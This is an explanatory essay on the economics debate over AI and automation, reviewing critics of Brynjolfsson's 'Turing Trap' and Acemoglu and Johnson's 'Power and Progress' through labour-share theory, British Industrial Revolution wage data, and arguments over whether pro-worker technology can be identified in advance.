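# Critics of the Turing Trap and "Power and Progress"

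## The argument under attack

*The Turing Trap* (2022) and *Power and Progress* (2023) are works of economics about who gains when machines take over human work. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, wrote the first, an essay for the journal *Dædalus*. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both of MIT, wrote the second, a book covering a thousand years of technological history. All three economists argue that technology that replaces workers can leave most people worse off even while it makes the economy richer, so society should steer inventors towards technology that helps workers. Acemoglu and Johnson restated the argument as it applies to AI in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), written with David Autor, also an MIT economist.

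The terms "automation" and "augmentation" recur throughout the dispute. Automation means using machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Augmentation means using them to make people more capable, at old tasks or new ones.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's title refers to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test a machine's intelligence by asking whether it could pass for a human. Researchers have tried to build human-like AI ever since, and Brynjolfsson thinks success would push wages down, because an employer who can buy a machine that does what a worker does will pay the worker less. A bulldozer has the opposite effect. It lets its driver do something no human body can, so an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel.

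Brynjolfsson worries that workers will lose bargaining power as well as wages. He draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls an indispensable asset has leverage over everyone who needs it. For most of history, useful know-how was such an asset, and employers could not own it because it was in workers' heads. Once it is in software, a company can own, copy and concentrate it. Brynjolfsson grants that a fully automated society could still share its wealth widely, but people living on their share could do little to resist if the owners changed their minds. The trap is that people would have no power and no way to improve their lot. As a warning, he cites free trade, where economists promised that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners reneged once they had the power to.

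He also argues that automation creates less value than augmentation. Suppose Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. Nobody would have had to herd sheep or weave tunics, but the Greeks would still have relied on clay pots, horse-drawn carts and bloodletting. Most of the wealth created since then has come from goods that even ancient kings didn't have, and making them required new kinds of work. The example doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that invention stops once jobs are automated. Machines that could do every job in a modern economy would do the research too.

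Brynjolfsson argues that three groups have incentives to automate too much, even if augmentation is worth more. Technologists find copying a human skill a convenient research project because humans have already shown that the task is possible. Executives find it easier to swap a machine into one existing task than to redesign a business, and labour is usually their largest cost. Policymakers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Employers also don't bear all the harm their decisions cause, because lost work hurts families and towns that have no say in the matter.

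Brynjolfsson says he is not arguing for slowing technology down, and his argument does not depend on mass unemployment. In August 2026 he said there was still no sign of job destruction across the economy, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He proposes tax reform and support for training to remove the excess incentives to automate. He prefers these to rules about particular technologies partly because, as he concedes in an endnote, the line between complements and substitutes "can be trickier in practice" than in theory. Some of his critics think this concession undermines most of his argument.

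### How automation can lower wages

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo developed much of the theory behind these claims. Their task framework treats production as a set of tasks, each done by labour or by capital. Technology can move tasks from one to the other or create new tasks.

In a made-up example, wiring a building takes electricians 100 hours, 60 to pull the cable through the walls and 40 to connect and test it. At $40 an hour, the labor costs $4,000.

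- **Displacement.** A robot arrives that pulls the cable for $1,400. Electricians now work 40 hours on each building instead of 100.
- **Productivity.** The job costs $3,000, a quarter less than before, so builders order more wiring, and they have money left to spend on other things that people make. This raises demand for labour. But orders would have to grow two and a half times to win back all the lost hours within the trade, which is a lot to expect from a 25% price cut.
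- **New tasks.** Buildings start to need fibre-optic networks and occupancy sensors, which take electricians 30 hours to plan and install. Each building now provides 70 hours of work.

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land. In the example it starts at 100%, drops to 53% when the robot arrives and recovers to 67% with the new tasks.

Now suppose the robot costs $2,300. Builders would still use it, because it replaces $2,400 of labour. The same 60 hours disappear, but the price of the job falls by only 2.5% and hardly anyone orders more wiring. Acemoglu calls this so-so automation, because it displaces workers while raising productivity only a little. His standard example is the supermarket self-checkout, which mostly transfers work to customers and wealth to shareholders, according to MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can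 solve* (2023).

What happens to pay depends on the balance. Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share:

average pay = (output ÷ workers) × labour share

Automation raises value added per worker and lowers labour's share of it. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the labour share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Value added per worker therefore had to rise by about 60% to keep average pay the same.

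Acemoglu and Johnson call the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages the "productivity bandwagon". In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), they trace the mistake to confusing average output with marginal output. Productivity statistics measure average output per worker, but employers decide whether to hire based on marginal output, which is the amount one more worker would add. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, a formula common in economics textbooks, the two always rise in proportion. Automation can raise average output without raising marginal output. A factory that needs only a few people to mind its machines can have enormous output per worker and no use for another worker.

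In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) show that in their model new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. However, they inferred these effects from industry-level data and did not count the tasks themselves.

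### Choice, power and reform

The book makes this theory part of a political argument that begins with the claim that technology can develop in more than one direction. Henry Ford's electrified assembly lines automated some car-building work, but Acemoglu and Johnson stress how much new work they generated, both in the factories and among the firms that supplied parts or served motorists. US production rose from about 30,000 cars in 1900 to two or three million in the 1920s. Acemoglu and Johnson think that today's engineers face a comparable choice between "machine intelligence", which imitates people, and "machine usefulness", which equips them. Unger and Narayanan (2026) have since taken up the idea in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, where they reject what they see as Silicon Valley's assumption that AI inherently favours automation.

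*Power and Progress* argues that the direction technology takes depends on who has power. People with wealth, office or prestige persuade everyone else to share their vision of what technology is for. Power also determines who keeps the proceeds, so even a helpful invention may do little for workers who cannot bargain. Medieval windmills raised farm output, but the surplus went into building cathedrals while the peasants stayed poor. Industrial workers in Britain and elsewhere began to share in the gains when new tasks arrived together with trade unions and the vote. According to the book, workers stopped sharing in the gains after 1980, when American managers came to believe that their duty to shareholders meant holding down labour costs. Historians dispute several of these cases.

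The third claim is that society can change course, as reformers did in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century. In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from the book, Acemoglu and Johnson describe the problem as an "unbalanced portfolio" of innovations, too heavy on automation and surveillance. They do not propose to ban automation, and they accept that bureaucrats will not design the algorithms. According to MIT News, their proposals include data ownership rights for internet users, tax reform that rewards employment over automation, public support for a wider range of research, a tax on digital advertising, and repeal of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

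*Power and Progress* complains that AI replaces people and that it does their work badly. In 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson thought AI incapable of essential tasks that call for social interaction, flexibility and communication. Replacing people with a poor substitute gives so-so automation, which displaces workers and brings little benefit. As AI improves, the second complaint weakens, because better and cheaper output creates more demand elsewhere. But the first can grow stronger, because more capable AI displaces people from more tasks, perhaps including the new ones that were supposed to employ them.

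### The 2026 restatement

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies more precisely, as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They explain that expertise is well paid only if somebody needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year in the United States and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost any adult can learn the crossing guard's job in a few days.

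Scarcity makes the definition a demanding one. The paper sorts technologies into five categories, and only one passes without qualification.

| Category | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
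| Automation | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New-task-creating | Fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes |

The top row is surprising because a tool that helps electricians work faster can also hurt them. It lowers the price of their work, and if the price falls by more than their output rises, they earn less. Much of what people loosely call augmentation therefore fails the test, so "pro-worker" is a narrower term than Brynjolfsson's.

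Of three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, only one does no harm to incumbents. The first guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, which destroys the value of the mechanic's training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also lets novices compete with veterans. The third retrains mechanics to service spacecraft, which harms no incumbents because almost nobody does that job yet. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such a tool may be rare.

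Their real cases come with similar hedges. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. The authors count an AI helper for cleaners as potentially pro-worker, but not Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers, although they guess that the two use much the same technology. Their paper classifies technologies, yet they admit that the difference here is one of intention.

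A market might neglect tools that raise productivity partly because of the incentives of the firms that buy AI. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, a premium that economists call a rent, and a firm can capture it by automating their jobs. Suppose a worker costs $50 an hour and could earn $30 in another job. A machine that costs $45 an hour saves the firm $5. If the worker would produce $30 of output elsewhere, the economy has spent $45 to free up $30 of labour and is $15 poorer. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms do aim automation at high-rent tasks. Managers in conflict with a union may also automate to weaken it.

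Other alleged failures lie with the developers. Leading AI companies have built their businesses on selling automation software, and start-ups design products that those companies will want to buy. In October 2026, Acemoglu again blamed the large developers' business models, according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026). The 2026 paper also blames ideology, arguing that computer scientists treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that exceeds all human capabilities, as their field's highest goal.

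The diagnosis has less support than the theory. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdote. They also expect markets to correct some of these failures in time, so their argument rests mostly on rents and entrenched business models. Finally, it depends heavily on their assumption that AGI is far off, because a machine that could do everything people do could take the new tasks as well.

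### Where the critics aim

The full argument needs five premises, but not every policy it supports depends on all five. If nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be good, for instance, subsidizing the good ones makes little sense, but stronger unions or more redistribution might still help. Each premise has its own critics.

1. **Higher productivity does not reliably raise wages.** Economic historians dispute how far the Industrial Revolution bears this out. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that the book's examples do not show out-of-touch technologists inventing the wrong things and hurting workers.
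2. **Someone can tell in advance which technologies will help workers.** Tadepalli (2026), in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI*, replies that the effect depends on the economy and not on the tool, since automation can make a product so cheap that the industry ends up hiring. The economist Joshua Gans, who debated Acemoglu on Twitter in the posts collected as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), objects to the five categories.
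3. **Left alone, the powerful choose too much automation.** The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, scoffs at the idea of a Silicon Valley clique imposing its vision on everyone else.
4. **Government can improve on that choice at a tolerable cost.** A reviewer for the free-market Independent Institute doubts that officials can foresee where technology is going, or keep special interests from capturing the policy. Tax specialists ask what the steering would cost.
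5. **Workers can gain enough power to make government act.** Here the attack comes from the left. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against his critics at The Economist but finds his proposals too vague, and a second article in the socialist magazine, *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), asks for a fuller account of class and of how workers organise.

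## Does the history support the book?

The most important case in *Power and Progress* is Britain's early Industrial Revolution. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Acemoglu and Johnson write that technology was advancing rapidly but "real incomes of the majority stagnated". The book's blurb, which the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reprints, extends the stagnation to the "first hundred years of industrialization". No wage series in this dispute shows a full century of stagnation. Even the pessimists find wages growing by the 1840s, so the serious argument is about the sixty or seventy years before that.

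### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen has contributed most to the pessimistic case. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. The rate of profit doubled, and labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. Wages then caught up, growing faster than output per worker for the rest of the century. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In its magazine, the IMF (2025) still presents Allen's account as the basic pattern.

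Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, repeated the comparison with newer national accounts in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He kept Allen's series for what workers could buy with their pay, but came to a different view of how Britain divided its income.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real wages (1770 = 100) | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen |
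|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 56% | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 59% | 48% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 59% | 49% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 60% | 44% |

Noah Smith relies on the 1820 row, where wages are up 12% and output per worker 16%. Stopping in 1820 favors his argument, because by 1840 the gap had widened, with wages up 27% and output per worker 44%, and it didn't narrow again until about 1850. In Crafts's figures for Allen's own period, 1780 to 1840, wages rose 21% and output per worker 38%. Workers' living standards did lag behind output for decades, but by much less than Allen thought.

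The disagreement about labour's share is larger, and it comes partly from which prices are used to measure wages and output. Suppose a mill hand earns 10 shillings a week for making cloth that sells for 20. Better machines double the amount of cloth, and its price halves. The week's cloth still sells for 20 shillings and the mill hand still gets 10, so labour's share remains half. But mill hands spend most of their money on bread, which costs the same as before. Output per worker has doubled, but the mill hand is hardly better off and the mill owner is no richer, because the gain has gone to the people who buy cloth.

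Anyone who compared output with living standards in this example would conclude that labour's share had halved. To calculate the share correctly, wages and output have to be measured in the same prices:

labour share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ (output ÷ workers)

Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought, because good annual figures for the prices of everything Britain produced did not exist yet. The difference matters because many buyers of British cloth were foreigners. In 1840 a given quantity of British exports bought little more than half the imports it had bought in 1801.

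Allen did check his result in money values, which avoids the problem, and still found a fall, though only from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But Crafts points out that Allen's later estimates, which use contemporary tables of families and their incomes, put the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Profits did grow, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, mostly at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts calls this a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche".

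### Slow wages or slow growth?

Crafts argues that wages grew slowly because there were few gains to share, not because capitalists took them. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, so wages that kept pace with it would have risen only 16% in the fifty years to 1820. The famous inventions affected a small part of the economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of workers even in 1851, and steam added about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1800 and 1830.

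Meanwhile the population was growing three times as fast as it had before 1770. Crafts estimates that growth that fast would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, so a small rise in wages looks like a good outcome.

Slow productivity growth doesn't refute Acemoglu and Johnson by itself, because so-so automation would also produce slow growth and poor wages. Labour's share of income is the better test, because automation without enough new tasks should lower it, while slow growth alone should leave it unchanged. On the newer figures it rose slightly after 1800, which favours Crafts.

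The share could have stayed steady despite a lot of displacement if new work made up for it. Crafts thinks this happened, and notes that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But in their 2024 paper on David Ricardo and the historian E.P. Thompson, Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks were not central until the railways of the 1830s at the earliest, and not widespread until after 1850. The family figures cover only 1798 and 1846, so they can't show when the new jobs arrived.

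Even if Allen's original numbers are right, his explanation of them doesn't support the book's argument. In his model, the new technology raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. The owners reinvested those profits, and once investment had caught up with the technology, wages rose in line with productivity. He describes the surge in inequality as "intrinsic to the growth process". Acemoglu and Johnson instead attribute the later rise in wages to new tasks, trade unions and the vote. Someone who accepts Allen's whole account has little reason to think that Britain could have chosen better machines.

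The wage figures are also unsettled. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, argue against the view that living standards stagnated. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that the increase in real wages between 1770 and 1833 could be anything from 8% to 40%, depending on which wages and prices one uses. Much of the argument is about the price of bread. The economic historian Gregory Clark, an optimist about living standards, inferred it from the price of wheat, while Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, which is reasonable because a recorded price is usually better than an inferred one.

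Other historians question the use of day wages, on which most series depend, because nobody knows how many days a year people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, looked instead at workers hired by the year and concluded that older estimates understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2025), in *Predictive Modeling the Past*, have since used machine learning to re-estimate English wages from 1200 to 1900.

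None of this shows that labour's share collapsed. Crafts based his estimate on the pessimists' wage data, and higher wages would raise the share further. But the labour share is a national average that can hold steady while a particular trade is ruined, so optimists can also overreach when they rely on it. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, uses Crafts's findings against people who expect AI to enrich only the owners.

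### The handloom weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson's 2024 paper is about one such trade, handloom weaving. In the early 1700s, it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. More weavers were needed to use all the cheap yarn, so automation in spinning created a golden age for handloom weaving, and thousands of people, including many former spinners, took up the work at home.

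Weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and its buying power more than halved whichever price index one uses. Pay in cotton factories barely rose over the same period, from 121 pence to 124. Average pay across the cotton industry, then the most innovative in Britain, fell from 200 pence to 108. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he retracted the claim in print two years later. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed his mind.

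Crafts agrees that mechanisation was "devastating" for some workers. He adds the example of farm labourers who lost their winter earnings to threshing machines and rioted in the early 1830s. Both sides accept that automation can ruin a trade, but they differ over whether the weavers' fate was typical. The book's claim was about the majority, and evidence from one industry can't establish that.

The timing also complicates the weavers' story, because pay fell before power looms were common. In 1813 Britain had 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and by 1815 average pay in cotton had already dropped to 150 pence. Meanwhile people kept joining the trade, which was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and the number of weavers reached 240,000 in 1820. Overcrowding probably explains a good part of the early fall in pay. The power loom spread widely only in the 1820s, and by 1850 it had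 nearly eliminated handloom weaving.

Acemoglu and Johnson also blame politics. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the government stopped workers from bargaining together. This may help explain why factory hands gained so little from an industry that was making some of its owners rich, though slow growth elsewhere would have weakened their position too. The two economists make a stronger case that wages don't measure the whole loss. Weavers had set their own hours at home, and many kept weaving there on starvation wages when factories paid better, which suggests how much they disliked factory work.

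Noahpinion offers China and Bangladesh as counterexamples. Chinese garment workers used descendants of the same British machines while their wages soared, and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990 because of the garment industry. This shows that textile machinery doesn't doom workers to poverty. Acemoglu and Johnson agree, because in their theory the outcome also depends on who has power and how much demand expands. China and Bangladesh could sell to countries that were already rich.

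### Peasants, fertiliser and canals

The book's shorter examples have drawn more ridicule, some of it deserved. In a 2023 TLS review, the Toulouse economist Paul Seabright objected to the book's claim that in medieval Europe "there was little or no improvement in the living standards of most peasants" because a small elite took most of the extra output. He argues that real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, and that they fell again more than a century later because the population grew, not because feudalism returned.

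Seabright is right that the book's sentence is too sweeping. However, wages rose because the plague had made workers scarce, so their rise is weak evidence about who gained from windmills. The rise may also have been smaller than it looks, since Humphries and Weisdorf find that day wages overstate medieval incomes.

Smith's best example is fertiliser. The book includes Fritz Haber's artificial fertilisers in a list of inventions that "brought nothing like shared prosperity", on the grounds that Haber and others later used the same ideas to make chemical weapons. By common estimates, nitrogen fertiliser feeds about half the people alive. The book mentions that the fertilisers raised crop yields, which makes their place on the list even harder to understand.

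Smith's objection about the Panama Canal is weaker. He complains that the book calls the project a "colossal failure" and leaves out how prosperous the canal has made Panama. But two other reviews, Seabright's and one by the economic historian Bruno Caprettini, indicate that the book is describing the attempt by Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French builder of the Suez Canal, to cut a canal through Panama without locks. That attempt failed, and Panama owes its prosperity to the later American canal, which has locks.

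The Japanese example doesn't prove much for either side. Acemoglu and Johnson praise Japanese carmakers for combining automation with new tasks, and Smith answers that manufacturing wages in Japan have been falling since the early 1990s. But Japan also entered a long slump then, which would have held down pay whatever the carmakers did. Smith is inferring the effects of a technology from a whole country's wages, which he criticises Acemoglu and Johnson for doing elsewhere in his review.

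A reviewer in the conservative magazine City Journal complains more generally that the book plays down the role of governments, which enforced the arrangements that kept medieval peasants, American slaves and the builders of the Suez Canal at work. But Acemoglu and Johnson have not hidden the state's role. The reviewer concedes that the book reports the forced labour at Suez, including the Egyptian army's part in it, and the 2024 paper gives government coercion as a reason why British workers could not organise.

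The complaint does reveal a difference between the old cases and the new one. Lords and slaveowners could use force, while the book mostly describes today's technology executives as persuasive. It treats both force and persuasion as forms of power, but slavery is weak evidence of how a persuasive executive can affect wages.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, in a review on the Cato Institute's website, accuses Acemoglu and Johnson of using history "uncritically" and ignoring the other side. She says they praise the Progressive reformers without mentioning the movement's enthusiasm for eugenics and forced sterilisation. She also says they rely on a disputed school of historians who put slave-grown cotton at the centre of capitalism's rise, and that they deplore long factory hours as though farm hours had been shorter.

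The charge applies more to the book than to the 2024 paper, which discusses Clark's prices at length and responds directly to Kelly and colleagues. Some of McCloskey's examples, such as eugenics, are also more relevant to the reformers' reputation than to whether machines lowered wages.

Other reviewers liked the history. The left-wing economist Dean Baker, writing for the Washington think tank CEPR, welcomed the book's account of enclosure, the fencing-off of common land. In that account, farmers in many places had improved their crop rotations without enclosure, so its purpose was to give landlords more control. Scott Morton (2024) writes in *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?* that the historical cases illustrate how innovation has often led to the exploitation of workers.

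Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, predicts that the book will become essential reading, but he wanted more examples of "paths not taken". This is a serious gap, because evidence that a technology hurt workers doesn't show that society had a choice. To show that, the book needs cases where a different technology was within reach and would have been better for workers, and it has few.

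### American pay since the 1970s

The book's other main example of stagnation is the United States. It describes "declines in real wages" as a major part of recent trends in the American labour market, which Smith calls an error on Noahpinion. Real hourly pay, including benefits, has grown more slowly since 1973 but has still risen consistently. Smith also thinks that pay has largely kept up with productivity, and that the modest fall in labour's share mostly reflects rising land values. This resembles Crafts's argument about Britain, except that in the American case landowners gained.

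As with the weavers, much depends on whose pay is counted. In 2024 Acemoglu and Johnson made the narrower claim that real wages had fallen significantly for less educated Americans, which a rising average can't refute. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, finds that since the late 1970s only the top tenth of earners have had wage growth anywhere near productivity growth. Smith's average can also be right, because it includes those top earners.

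The book blames digital technologies for the divergence, calling them "the graveyard of shared prosperity". Smith checks this against a 2020 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages, though other studies dispute that result. The same paper found that investment in information technology generally had either no effect or a positive one. Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens, economists at the Economic Policy Institute, had pointed out this second finding before Smith did.

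The finding doesn't show that computers harmed no one, because a computer can replace a typist and help an engineer, and the two effects may cancel out in the totals. But the finding is awkward for a book that blames digital technology as a whole, especially when the data come from one of its authors. Smith concludes that nobody knows what automation has done to wages overall.

The Economic Policy Institute blames policy instead. Changing jobs is hard for workers, who may have to find new childcare or switch health insurance, so an employer can underpay them without losing them all. Pay can therefore settle anywhere within a range, depending on bargaining power. The institute argues that since 1979 governments have pushed pay towards the bottom of that range by failing to protect unions, leaving the minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerating high unemployment.

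Its best evidence is the late 1990s, when unemployment fell very low and wages rose across the board even as the internet spread and productivity growth picked up sharply. The episode was short, and the booming economy could have masked some displacement. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that digital technology was the main thing holding wages down.

The institute also argues that unusually slow productivity growth since the mid-2000s suggests technology has not been displacing workers especially fast. That inference is less secure, because so-so automation would also produce slow growth.

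Acemoglu and Johnson agree with the institute that workers lost power, but think the machines mattered too. The two causes are hard to separate because unions weakened in the same decades that automation spread, and each may have encouraged the other. If the institute is right, stronger unions and low unemployment would let workers gain from most new technologies, so governments would have much less need to choose among them.

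## Can automation and augmentation be told apart in advance?

Governments can steer technology towards helping workers only if someone can tell which technologies will help them early enough to act. In *The Turing Transformation*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) challenge the idea that anyone can. They take a model that Acemoglu had used to show that AI can lower wages, change one assumption, and find that the same AI can raise most workers' pay.

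### The Turing Transformation

The model has two tasks. Picture a repair shop where one task is diagnosing faults and the other is fixing them. Each repaired machine needs one unit of both, so output Y depends on whichever task the shop does less of:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Here y₁ is the amount of diagnosis and y₂ the amount of fixing. Everyone works two hours. Anyone can fix one machine an hour, but only a skilled worker can diagnose one an hour, and the others are so slow at it that nobody hires them to do both tasks. The remaining symbols, with made-up values, are:

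- α = 3, the number of workers, one of whom is skilled
- w = 0.2, what any worker could earn per hour in self-employment, counted in repaired machines
- β = 0.4, the share of output lost when one person no longer does both tasks
- c = 0.3, the cost of AI for each machine repaired

Before AI, the skilled worker spends an hour on each task and repairs one machine. Bargaining sets that worker's pay between 0.4, the income available elsewhere, and 1, the whole output. The other two earn 0.4 each in self-employment. The shop could have the skilled worker diagnose for two hours while someone else does the fixing, but the pair would repair only 1.2 machines instead of 2. After paying each of them 0.4, the shop would keep 0.4, less than the 0.6 it can keep by paying the skilled worker 0.4 to work alone.

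Now AI takes over diagnosis, and all three workers spend both hours fixing. Each repairs 1.2 machines after the coordination loss, and the AI costs 0.36. That leaves, per worker:

2(1 − β)(1 − c) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84

The unskilled workers' income more than doubles, while the skilled worker is worse off only if he was earning more than 0.84. Total income, including that of the self-employed, rises from 1.8 to 2.52. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation, in which automating a scarce skill opens better work to many people who lack it. It doesn't depend on the new tasks that Acemoglu regards as the main remedy for automation.

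Acemoglu's version sets α at 1, and the only worker is skilled. There is no unskilled worker to take up the easier work, so the same AI would cut the total from 1 to 0.84. The firm wouldn't adopt it, but could still lower the worker's wage by threatening to. With AI, it could pay the worker 0.4 and keep 0.44, so it has no reason to pay more than 0.56 for the worker's skill.

The figure of 0.84 assumes that workers capture the gain, because firms compete for them until they have paid out everything left after the cost of the AI. If the AI's owner could raise its price from 0.3 to about 0.67, the unskilled workers would be back at 0.4. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI companies will have that much market power. They also assume that everyone switches to AI, although the skilled worker would still produce more alone. Some of the premium for skill might therefore survive.

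The critics' best-known example is the London taxi driver, who spends three or four years memorising the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge. Phones now give everyone that skill. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but many more people can do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber, though not all of them made a living from it.

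Acemoglu and colleagues look at the same industry and do not call ride-hailing pro-worker, because it made the old drivers' expertise common and reduced their pay. They acknowledge that the new drivers, who gained, vastly outnumber the old ones. They expect self-driving taxis to come next. In the model, that would automate the second task too and leave nothing for any of the three workers to do, so a Turing Transformation lasts only as long as the rest of the job needs people.

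A call-centre study that Brynjolfsson himself co-wrote offers a similar case. Agents handling software problems received suggested replies from an AI system. The system copied what good agents already did, so an engineer would call it automation. The least productive agents improved substantially, while the best hardly improved at all.

Computers and the internet do things no person can, so by the same definition they are augmentation. Yet they helped educated workers most and displaced clerks and bookkeepers, which widened inequality. This example is weaker, because many economists, including Acemoglu, count office computers as automation. But if economists disagree about how to classify the computer, officials will struggle to classify a technology before it exists.

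### What inventors can foresee

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that most real technologies combine several of their five categories. Mixed effects alone don't rule out steering, since governments weigh winners against losers whenever they sign a trade deal. But officials need some idea of who will win and by how much. In his TLS review, Paul Seabright argues both that technologies have mixed effects and that economists can diagnose those effects after a technology arrives but can hardly predict them.

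*Power and Progress* describes a "menu of technologies" from which entrepreneurs choose. Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that he could not find one case in the book of a government or union pushing a company to choose a different technology for workers' sake. The American unions of the 1960s insisted on training, which helps workers adapt to machines that someone else has picked. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), Smith adds that in 1765 James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, let alone whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed.

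Smith also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody should continue training as a radiologist. By July 2026, according to Smith, hiring and salaries for radiologists had risen sharply. Smith credits AI with complementing their skills, but growing demand for scans could also have raised their pay. The increase therefore refutes Hinton's forecast but doesn't establish how AI affected radiologists' work. A government that had acted on the forecast by closing training places would have left hospitals short of radiologists.

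*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, adds the example of cash machines. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

A list of failed forecasts doesn't show how often forecasts fail, though. Agrawal and colleagues open their own paper with Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century undertaker who allegedly suspected a telephone operator of diverting his calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. He invented an automatic switch to get rid of operators, and a job that once employed more than 200,000 Americans has almost disappeared. Inventors can often tell which task a machine will take over, but they find it much harder to predict how much demand will grow or what new work will follow.

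Steering innovation may not require judging every project correctly. A fund that backs a hundred research projects only has to pick helpful ones more often than the market would, by enough to cover its costs and mistakes. Smith thinks even this is unrealistic, and compares a panel choosing projects to people "throwing darts at a dartboard". Neither he nor Acemoglu and Johnson offer a measured success rate for such judgements, so this part of the dispute rests on anecdotes.

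Acemoglu and colleagues try to make the task easier by choosing sectors rather than inventions. They propose starting with health care and education, which employ many skilled people whose judgement AI could support. But they admit they cannot forecast how employers will use a given tool. Employers might eventually find it more profitable to use the AI helper for cleaners, which the paper praises, for surveillance.

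### Sorting technologies by their results

Even the classification of old technologies in "Power and Progress" may depend on hindsight. The book treats textile machines as automation and railways as a source of new tasks. The City Journal reviewer replies that textile machines also created work for the people who built and serviced them, the merchants who sold the extra cloth and the dockers who shipped it. Smith asks why the book counts the telegraph as good for workers, though it replaced messengers, but blames modern communications for sending jobs abroad. Electricity created industries, but it also replaced candle-makers.

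Smith suspects that Acemoglu and Johnson infer the type of technology from what happened to wages afterward. On his reading, they would conclude that new tasks outweighed automation if wages rose, and that automation outweighed new tasks if wages stagnated. That reasoning would fit any outcome, so it couldn't predict how a new technology will affect wages.

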